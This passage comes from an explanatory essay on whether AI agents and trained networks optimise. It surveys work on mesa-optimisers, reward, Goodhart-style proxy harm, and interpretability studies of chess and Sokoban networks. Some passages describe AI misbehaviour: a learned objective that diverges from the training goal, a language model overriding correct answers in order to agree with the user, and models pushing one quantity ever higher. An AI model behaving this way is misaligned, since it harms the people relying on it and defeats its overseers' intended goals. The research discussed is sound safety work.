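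The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a different objection. The theorem derives a utility function from the four conditions, but it does not prove that an agent can be exploited if it breaks one of them. Thornley argues that an agent can break completeness without being exploitable. The earlier example had options that score (4, 3), (3, 3) and (2, 9) on two metrics. An agent that prefers one option to another only if the swap is a Pareto improvement might give up (4, 3) for (2, 9) and then (2, 9) for (3, 3), since it has no preference between the options in either swap. It would end up worse off than it started. Thornley proposes that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up (4, 3), the agent then refuses (3, 3), and it still has no preference between (2, 9) and either of the others.

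One reply is that such an agent would gain by settling its preferences in advance. Suppose it scores (3, 3) on its two metrics, and a coin toss decides whether someone will offer it (2, 9) or (9, 2) in exchange. If it accepts only Pareto improvements, it would decline either offer and keep (3, 3). If it commits beforehand to accepting either offer, its expected scores rise to (5.5, 5.5).

So gaps in a ranking can leave an agent worse off, but it can plan ahead without filling them. The agent could also commit to accepting only (2, 9), with expected scores of (2.5, 6), or only (9, 2), with (6, 2.5). None of these three plans is a Pareto improvement on another, and the agent can pick any of them without ranking them. An observer can then find weights that make its choice come out best. With equal weights, the best plan is (5.5, 5.5), and with nine tenths of the weight on the second metric,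 it is (2.5, 6). The agent has avoided a dominated plan and looks like a maximiser, but the observer found the weights after the agent chose, just as f came after P.

### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimising system by its behaviour. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. A behavioural definition is only useful if it excludes some systems, and this one excludes many. It applies to whole physical systems. For example, builders, together with their materials and site, form an optimising system because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

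Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which works like gradient ascent but moves downhill. The function is (x² − 2)², and each step subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the estimate x. From x = 1, where the slope is −4, the estimate moves to 1.004 and continues towards 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 mid-run, it moves back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if changed this way.

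Flint allows any number as the starting estimate, but the basin doesn't include every number. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once. From −1 it goes to −1.414, which is also a minimum. At 30 the slope is so steep that the estimate jumps to about −78 and then moves further away with every step. These cases show that an ordinary optimisation algorithm is an optimising system only within certain limits. This is consistent with the definition, since Flint expects every basin to have an edge.

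Billiard balls fail the test because moving one while they are rolling changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A ball in a valley passes, as does a tree, which grows towards its full size even after someone cuts off a branch. A tree has no separate part that does the optimising, and nothing in it needs to represent a goal. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together recover from more kinds of disturbance than the ball does alone.

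Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, had used a bottle cap as a test case for earlier definitions. The cap keeps the water molecules inside the bottle, a tiny part of the space they could occupy, so a definition based only on unlikely arrangements might class the cap as an optimiser. Flint's definition avoids this because the capped bottle merely stays in its target set, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

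This answer depends on the choice of target set. After someone shakes the capped bottle, the water settles at the bottom, from a wide range of starting positions and even after repeated shaking. If the target is settled water, the bottle is an optimising system for the same reason the ball in the valley is. *Defining optimization*, a set of notes on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), accepts that such systems optimise but treats agents as the more interesting class. It also lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases and reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

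A reviewer of Flint's essay thought the definition was too broad to single out the risks of AI, because it would also cover bacteria spreading through a population and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. In the reviewer's view, an agent must also learn, so that it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. A commenter objected that the definition sets no threshold for "small", so a target set that left out only one configuration of the basin would still be smaller than the basin.

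The definition also covers the agents that Heitzig's SatisfIA project aims to build. One of the project's examples of an aspiration is that a spacecraft's expected position in a week's time should be a particular point in space, with a standard deviation of at most 100 km and a relative speed of at most 1 km/h. An agent that met this aspiration from many starting positions, correcting its course after bad luck, would form an optimising system with its spacecraft. It would not be a maximiser, because it would accept any outcome within the limits. Someone worried about optimising systems in Flint's sense would therefore not be reassured to learn that an agent does not maximise.

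### Does optimisation take time?

A commenter on the essay objected that Flint's definition requires time. The problem of finding the x that maximises f(x) involves no time, and some methods solve such problems without approaching the answer gradually. For example, a computer could test a thousand options in parallel and select the best.

Gaussian elimination, which solves linear equations by removing one unknown at a time, was the main example. Take x + y = 5 and x − y = 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2y = 4, so y = 2 and x = 3. Solving these equations is also an optimisation problem, because the same point minimises (x + y − 5)² + (x − y − 1)². If a fault changes 2y = 4 to 2y = 6, elimination gives y = 3 and x = 2, and no later step corrects the error. Gradient descent on the sum of squares, with a step size of 1/8, would recover. From (2, 3) it moves to (2.5, 2.5),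 and each step halves its distance from (3, 2).

Flint replied that people rarely use one-shot methods in practice and that most solvers have an iterative procedure at their core. He overstated this, since standard software solves ordinary linear systems by a version of elimination. But he conceded the main point, that one-shot methods count as optimisation in normal usage and fall outside his definition. He said he was mainly interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite disturbances, and that "optimizing system" might not be quite the right name for them.

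Another commenter wanted to distinguish a "maximiser", which finds the highest value of a function with no reference to time, from an "optimiser", which starts from some state and finds a better one. This is almost the reverse of Heitzig's usage, since an "optimiser" in this sense only improves. Because usage differs in this way, two people can agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether it optimises. The commenter considered using "improver" instead of "optimiser" but thought readers would be slower to understand it.

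### An optimal program need not optimise

A program can also be the best one available without doing any optimising of its own. Russell and Subramanian reach this conclusion in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* by considering computing time. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the action with the highest expected utility, but working out which action that is takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. Their example is a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

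They therefore moved the maximisation from actions to programs. Let M be a machine, let E be the set of environments the agent may face, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of what happens when program l runs on M. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that M can run.

The utility function is part of the designer's problem. Russell and Subramanian note that an agent may contain an explicit representation of it but does not need one.

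In one of Russell and Subramanian's models, a machine sorts letters. It has several rules for reading an address, each with a running time and a quality, meaning the expected reward from acting on its recommendation at the start. Suppose three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs only the second rule. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for any known deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. The program runs that rule without comparing it with the others, because the designer has already done so. The model treats each rule as a black box, so it leaves open whether the rule itself involves any optimisation.

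The slow chess program is the opposite case, since it optimises at every move but loses on time. "Optimising" describes how a program works and "optimal" how it ranks against its alternatives, and neither implies the other.

This causes some difficulty for Heitzig's criterion. The designer of the letter sorter has maximised a utility function defined on histories of the world, the kind SatisfIA does not want an agent to maximise. If a learning algorithm had done the same search, Heitzig's objection to maximising learners would apply to the result, however simple the winning program was. SatisfIA responds by requiring designers to write the decision algorithm themselves rather than let it emerge from training. Whether training can also produce a network that carries out its own search is a separate question.

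### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

If nobody can inspect an agent's decision procedure, its behaviour is the only evidence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system to the extent that this helps them predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

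Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To test whether it is pursuing cheese, give the outcome "cheese" a utility of 1 and "no cheese" a utility of −1. The mouse may pursue cheese without being very good at it, so the method makes one prediction for each level of success. Each prediction is the most random policy that reaches that level, because a less random one would assume something more about the mouse. For a single choice like this one, the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is

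e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

At β = 0 the prediction is 50/50, and as β grows it approaches certainty. The best prediction for this mouse has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8.

The next step is to score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A coin-toss prediction scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two directions, and one that moves at random has a MEG of 0. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the MEG, because halving β then gives the same prediction. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases, but they leave it unsigned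 for simplicity.

The as-if construction is a problem for this measure too, because every deterministic policy gets the highest score if the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the user choose variables that exclude those actions, such as the position of the cheese or later states of the world. A defender of the coherence argument needs the same kind of restriction to answer Shah. The text a language model outputs is its actions, so measuring its goal-directedness towards that text is not very informative.

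MacDermott and colleagues tested maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. When they made the agent act at random more often, its MEG fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the MEG of an optimal agent with respect to the true reward also fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, MEG stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal square, so it behaved as if it had a narrower goal than the one it was built to pursue.

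Two almost identical policies can also get very different MEG scores if one different choice at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. Partly for this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think studying an agent's internal mechanism could have advantages over studying its behaviour, although in 2024 they considered the behavioural approach more practical. Even with better data, MEG would give the same score to an agent that computes the best move and one that looks it up in a complete table, because they behave identically.

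### Four systems under the two criteria

The table's behavioural column applies Flint's definition, and its procedural column shows whether the system itself is given an objective function and searches for that function's maximum.

| System | Behavioural criterion | Procedural criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of optimal moves | Yes, if the stored moves lead to a win from many positions, including those reached after a disturbance | No. It retrieves a move, although whoever compiled the table may have optimised |
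| Thermostat, with its heater and house | Yes. The temperature returns to the set range after someone opens a window, within the heater's capacity | No. It compares the temperature with a threshold |
| Gradient ascent | Yes, within the region from which it converges | Yes under Heitzig's footnote, which includes local maxima. Under SatisfIA's glossary, only where it finds an approximate global maximum, as on a concave function |
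| Argmax planner | Only if its actions bring the world to a small target set and it can correct for disturbances. A planner with a badly wrong model may fail | Yes, even if its model is wrong and the result is poor |

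## Do trained neural networks optimise in this sense?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones its engineers want. Training therefore searches over parameters, but the finished network may not search over anything. For example, a network trained to recognise cats might classify a new photograph just by multiplying and adding numbers in a fixed order.

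### Training

Most training uses some form of gradient descent. At each step the learning algorithm takes a small sample of the data, computes the slope of the loss on that sample, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces that loss. Because the sample differs from the full data, a step can make the overall loss worse. Suppose a network has one parameter w and two training examples, with losses (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². The average loss is lowest at w = 2, where it equals 1. If w is at 2 and the next step uses only the first example, the slope is 2, and moving by a tenth of that takes w to 1.8 and raises the average loss to 1.04.

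Training can therefore optimise without improving at every step. It meets Heitzig's definition because someone specifies the loss beforehand and the algorithm keeps moving towards lower values of it, with no level that counts as low enough. Training still counts as optimisation when engineers stop it before it reaches a minimum, as they usually do. For example, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a game-playing agent for 250 million moves, a limit that doesn't depend on how close the agent is to a minimum. The definition also covers local and approximate minima, so training can meet it even though a neural network's loss generally isn't convex and its local minima may not be global.

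The engineers' goal is less clear. They often stop when the loss on data held back from training no longer falls, even though the training loss could go lower. An engineer might also stop as soon as the network reaches the accuracy a customer asked for. That engineer uses an optimiser but only wants to improve the accuracy to a set level.

### When a network is itself an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. Learning algorithms qualify because they search through parameters, but a network that classifies images generally does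 not. The paper calls a network a *mesa-optimiser* if training leads it to do its own search, and calls the objective it uses in that search its *mesa-objective*.

The mesa-objective may differ from the one used in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to find the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. The agent may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would search competently for the furniture instead of the doors.

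This definition is looser than Heitzig's in one respect, because the search has to look for high-scoring options but not necessarily the highest-scoring one. A network that examined plans until it found one scoring at least 24 would arguably be a mesa-optimiser, but it wouldn't be aiming for a maximum. To show that a network maximises, a researcher would have to find several options represented inside it, a score for each, and a step that selects the highest-scoring one. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a network that searches will pursue a coherent objective, though they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

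### Does a network seek its reward?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also denies that reward is a kind of utility function. In his view, reward shapes the network's internal processes. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens the processes that recognise rubbish, move the robot towards it and put it away.

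The arithmetic of a simple learning rule shows what he means. Suppose the robot picks up a piece of rubbish with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter, and ignores it otherwise. After each action the learning algorithm changes θ by

α × reward × (slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability),

where α is the step size. At θ = 0 the probability is 0.5. If the robot picks up the rubbish and earns a reward of 1, the slope is 1 − p = 0.5, so with α = 1 the new θ is 0.5 and the probability rises to 0.62. With a reward of 0, nothing changes. The reward only scales the change in θ. The robot never receives it as an input, and if the engineer switches the reward off after training, the robot goes on picking up rubbish as before. If it never pressed a button that hands out reward, no update ever made button-pressing more likely.

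On average, this rule moves θ in the direction that increases expected reward. Turner's argument concerns what the trained network seeks, so it is compatible with saying that training optimises expected reward.

The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* asked for proofs or experiments to settle the matter. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The reply is most convincing for agents such as MuZero, whose designers built the pursuit of predicted reward into the decision procedure. MuZero, a game-playing system, learns to predict the results of its actions, including the reward, and searches those predictions for the best action. Other readers pointed out that many agents without such a search still learn to estimate future reward, and that language models can reason about reward because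 their training text discusses it.

Turner's mechanism shows that training on reward needn't produce an agent that seeks reward. It doesn't rule out such an agent, and his first claim is stronger than the mechanism supports. Researchers have to look inside a given network to find out which objective, if any, it has learned.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program, which tries out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability. They wanted to know whether the network had learned to consider future moves or relied on rules of thumb about the current position.

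Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network could not. Their main technique was activation patching. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output, and Leela has a separate set for each square of the board. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. If this made the correct move much less likely, the original activations for that square held information needed to find the move.

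The square where the player's piece would land two turns ahead was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, patching the most sensitive remaining square in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from activations, to predict the move two turns ahead. It was 92 per cent accurate, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

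This is good evidence that Leela anticipates later moves in difficult positions and uses them to choose its current move. It isn't evidence of maximisation, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) came closer to testing that. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, so its choice between the two moves depends partly on where each would lead. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, although they were weak by then. He could not tell whether the network was truly planning or matching sophisticated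 patterns, and his experiment didn't identify a score for each line.

A later experiment on Leela makes it harder to call the network a maximiser. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at an earlier layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Look-ahead worked much as it did in the puzzles Leela solved, but something in the last layers overrode it.

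Leela has a second output that estimates who will win from a position. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move Leela chose. A program that compared the two estimates and took the higher would nearly always have been right. So in nearly all of these positions, the network does not choose the move that maximises its own estimate of winning.

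Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, and the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers altered the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. The training objective doesn't explain the override, because it would have put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move in these positions. The network had apparently applied caution that works in most games to positions where it loses.

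They selected these puzzles because the network failed on them, so the results don't describe its usual play. It solved 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With enough time, the complete engine finds the winning move in the puzzles the network gets wrong, because its search program explores the consequences of each move it considers. Whether Leela searches therefore depends on whether "Leela" means the engine or the network inside it.

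### Plans in a box-pushing game

The strongest evidence of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues studied a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, so it was given no model of how its actions change the board. They counted the network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

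Bush and colleagues used probes to predict, from the activations for each square, whether the agent would later step onto the square or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed a route across the board. To test whether the agent used this route, they built 200 levels in which it could walk either a short way or a long way to the boxes. Without intervention, it took the short way. When they changed the activations to encode the long way, it took the long way and solved the level in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they changed. Changes based on random probes worked in at most 34 per cent of cases. Rerouting a box succeeded less often, in 56.2 to 80.6 per cent of cases.

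These experiments establish that the network has a plan and acts on it. The evidence that it *evaluates* plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the decoded route first runs into an obstacle and then changes to a longer route that works, but they call this evidence qualitative.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans, evaluates them and selects the one with the highest value. In a network of the same design, they could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy, but they could not find a value attached to each plan. Extra thinking time improved the plans, but the benefit did not correspond to the number of positions a standard search algorithm would have had to examine.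 They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search explicitly.

A year later, part of the same team reached a different conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network stores its plan in 59 "path channels", grids of activations that mark where a box or the agent will move in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with only 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

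The network builds a route from both ends, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the one with the stronger activation remains. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as an approximate argmax, and they conclude that mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist.

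The case is strong on two of the three requirements, since the network represents alternative routes and selects between them. It is weaker on the third, the score. In training, each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, so a search for the highest reward would have to account for route length. The competing activations do not encode length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first.

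Suppose one route is 4 squares long, another is 7, and each grows by one square per tick. The shorter route connects at tick 4 and suppresses the other, although no part of the network compares 4 with 7. If the shorter route started four ticks late, it would need until tick 8 to connect, and the longer route would suppress it at tick 7. The real network extends its routes from both ends and by more than one square at a time, but Taufeeque and colleagues used the same principle to make it take the longer of two paths.

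By the looser definition, this network is plausibly an optimiser, if activation strength counts as an explicitly represented objective. It doesn't clearly meet SatisfIA's definition, because nobody has found it computing a predicted value for each plan and maximising that value. The network also came to prefer short routes without representing the penalty that taught it to. It therefore learned something other than its reward, as Turner describes, although a single puzzle game can't settle what larger systems learn.

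### Language models

Researchers know much less about how language models make decisions. One of the clearest results comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They reported that before Claude 3.5 Haiku started the second line of a rhyming couplet, it already represented words that could end the line, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. This shows that the model considered more than one later word and wrote towards one of them, but not that it gave each word a score and looked for the highest. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt on which researchers tested them, whereas their own analysis of a network's parameters applies to every input.

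Johannes von Oswald and colleagues described something closer to optimisation in the mathematical sense. They argued in 2023 that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can fit a straight line to examples in their input by internally reducing the error of the fit. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then the number 3, such a network would output 6. The error is a given function with a minimum, so on this account the network optimises. But Taufeeque and colleagues point out that fitting a line is not the behaviour of an agent. They consider it unresolved whether today's AI agents, which appear to reason, optimise a goal internally.

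Language models may also have an override like the one in the chess network. Sandmann and colleagues cite work in which a language model's middle layers contained the correct answer, but its late layers replaced it. This happened after the prompt gave false examples or, in a 2026 study, because the model tended to agree with the user.

### Tests with a target to hold

Another approach is to give a language model a task in which more is not better, as Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose did in *BioBlue* (2025). In some of their simulations the model had to keep a quantity near a target over many steps, much as an animal regulates its body temperature. In others it had to balance several objectives. The models often did well at first, and in some runs they succeeded to the end, but in others they began to push one quantity ever higher, neglected the rest and seldom recovered. These failures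 mostly occurred in long runs with several or competing objectives. *BioBlue* compares them to the behaviour of a runaway optimiser and suggests that the models have an underlying bias towards maximising a single objective.

*SimulCost* (2026) records a related failure in language models that had to choose settings for physics simulations. The instructions stated that every attempt added to the cost. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases in which a model reached an adequate result early but kept looking for the "optimal solution". In other cases, a model stopped as soon as the simulation converged and missed a more efficient setting. The models seem to judge badly when a result is good enough, which can look like relentless optimisation in some runs and carelessness in others.

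Neither kind of test reveals the procedure behind the behaviour. Suppose a model has to keep a food store between 8 and 12 units while 2 units are eaten each day. It adds 2 a day for fifty days, then 3, then 4, then 5, and the store rises above 12 units. Three explanations fit this record. The model may be comparing the available actions and choosing the one that leads to the largest store. It may be continuing the rising sequence of its last few numbers, as a system trained to predict text might. Or it may have stopped taking the upper limit into account and defaulted to a rule that more food is good.

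Changing the task could separate some of them. If adding more than 10 units at once spoiled the whole store, and the model had this information, a model maximising the store would never add more than 10, while one continuing a sequence would go on to 11. Even then, a model that had learned a rule against spoiling food would behave like the maximiser.

The chess puzzles show that behaviour can be misleading. Leela found the winning line and then discarded it, but someone who saw only its moves would conclude that it had missed the line, and would probably recommend training it to look further ahead. Similarly, a language model that overfills the store may be maximising, or it may have worked out the right amount and then written a different number.

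## Why might optimising a metric do harm that improving it does not?

Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between two goods, m and u. People value both but measure only m. The true value of a division is √m + √u, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before it. The agent's proxy for this value is m alone.

| m | u | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
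| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the agent starts at m = 2, improving the proxy also improves true value until m = 5. Raising m further lowers true value, but people are no worse off than at the start until m passes 8. An agent that maximises m continues to m = 10, and no other division of the ten units has a lower true value. Moving the last unit gains 0.16 from m and loses 1 from u, and this net loss accounts for nearly two thirds of the fall from the peak.

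However, improving a metric can also do harm. An agent that starts at m = 6 does harm with its first improvement, and one that improves m whenever it can will end at 10, just like the maximiser. Something other than the proxy has to make the agent stop in time, because the proxy rises by 1 with every unit moved, both before and after the peak.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example, m remains a good guide for part of the way even though it is the target, so it also matters how far the agent pushes m. Heitzig's argument against powerful optimisers depends on a gap like this between metric and value. The gap follows from his premise that nobody can specify welfare accurately.

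### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models when such a gap makes optimisation harmful. In the model, the world has several attributes that people care about, each with a lower bound. True utility U is continuous, and both U and a cost function C increase strictly with every attribute. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so resources are limited and increasing any attribute uses some of them up. The agent's proxy is a continuous function that increases strictly with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

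The theorems apply when the agent changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible level, or grows without limit if there is none. The condition on the score makes the agent an optimiser. An agent that takes ever smaller steps can improve its score forever without meeting this condition, in which case the theorems don't apply to it.

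If the world converges to some state under such an agent, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy score. The agent could then raise the score by spending those resources on a measured attribute, so the state could not have been the proxy's maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and because users' attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement and no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy is highest when those two are about 7.07 each and the others are zero, which gives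 a true utility of about 14.1. In the simulation, which started with high diversity and well-being, true utility ended below its starting level whichever pair the proxy used.

Driving an omitted attribute to its lower bound may do little harm, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition to prove that true utility must fall. The condition is that, for every level v, the set of all states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ v, ignoring the lower bounds, is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than v. They prove that the condition holds if and only if optimising any such proxy eventually lowers true utility to any chosen level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

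In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in which the harm depends heavily on how far the neglected attribute can fall. A state has two attributes, x and y, and is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the agent maximises a proxy, x. The best state has about 3.32 of each attribute, for a total of 6.64. If y cannot fall below 0, the agent ends with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. If y can fall to −10, the agent lowers it to −10. This frees less than one of the 20 units of resources and raises x by only 0.07, while the total drops to −5.68.

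### Two weaker conditions

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that true utility falls. In his example, compactness holds and y cannot fall below 0. An agent that starts at (2, 2) and optimises the proxy raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, because it runs out of y to give up.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. Suppose true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks states exactly as x + y does but is always above 0. The set for v = 0 then contains every feasible state, including those with arbitrarily negative y, so it is unbounded and not compact. The agent still ends in the same corner, far from the best state, so a lower bound on utility does not prevent optimising a proxy from doing harm.

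Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted attributes at their lower bounds, so under this condition it never maximises true utility. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted attribute is above its lower bound at the start, and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its bound is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

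In Neth's example, a start at (2, 2) satisfies Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance. A start at (3, 3) satisfies both, and optimising x from there lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25. In the square-root example, any start that uses all ten units and has some of both goods satisfies Actual Balance, because the square of true value is (√m + √u)² = 10 + 2√(mu), which is smallest when m or u is zero. If most of the units start unused, maximising m can still do some good. From m = 1 and u = 1, it raises true value from 2 to 3.16.

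We need to know little about the true utility function to apply either condition, only which states are best for Minimal Balance and how states rank for Actual Balance. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it directly compares the starting state with the kind of state in which the agent will end. It does show what a defender of a proxy has to deny. A university department that rewards publication counts, for instance, would have to claim that enough papers can make up for their having no significance at all. Both conditions concern only where optimisation ends, so we can't use them to work out how soon the harm begins.

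Neth measures the damage in two ways. The ideal loss is the true utility of the best state minus that of the state reached by maximising the proxy. The actual loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state reached. In the square-root example with m = 2 at the start, the ideal loss is 1.31 and the actual loss is 1.08. If finding and maximising the true function used up less than 1.31 units of utility, doing so would be better than maximising the proxy.

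### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the agent to change the omitted attributes. With those fixed, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. But this rule may leave the agent little to do. In the square-root example, all ten units are already in use, so the agent can't increase m without reducing u.

They also consider letting a person replace the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, because the agent might sacrifice a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which gives up an omitted attribute only when it puts the resources into the proxy. They then define the sensitivity of attribute i as

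(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the gain in true utility per unit of resources. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, improving it also improves true utility, at least for small changes.

In the square-root example, the sensitivity of m is 1/(2√m). At m = 2 it is 0.35, compared with 0.18 for u, so shifting effort to m helps. The two sensitivities are equal at m = 5, where the person should change the proxy or stop the agent. With more attributes, the person can repeatedly tell the agent to trade off the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and leave the rest alone. If U is concave and C is convex, this process converges to the best feasible state.

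Neth replies that this method requires people to measure the sensitivity of every attribute in every state the agent reaches, but people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about.

### When the agent misjudges what people want

A proxy can also cover every attribute but give some the wrong weight. In *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, Heitzig (2024) presents two models of such errors that he developed with Simon Dima.

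In one of them, an agent shops for a household with a fixed budget. If it spends a fraction fⱼ of the budget on good j, the household's utility is, up to a constant,

u = Σ cⱼ log fⱼ,

where cⱼ is how much the household values good j. With C as the sum of these weights, the best plan is to spend the fraction cⱼ/C on each good. The agent has only estimates ĉⱼ, with sum Ĉ, so it spends ĉⱼ/Ĉ instead. The household loses

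L = Σ cⱼ log[(cⱼ/C) / (ĉⱼ/Ĉ)].

This is C times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another.

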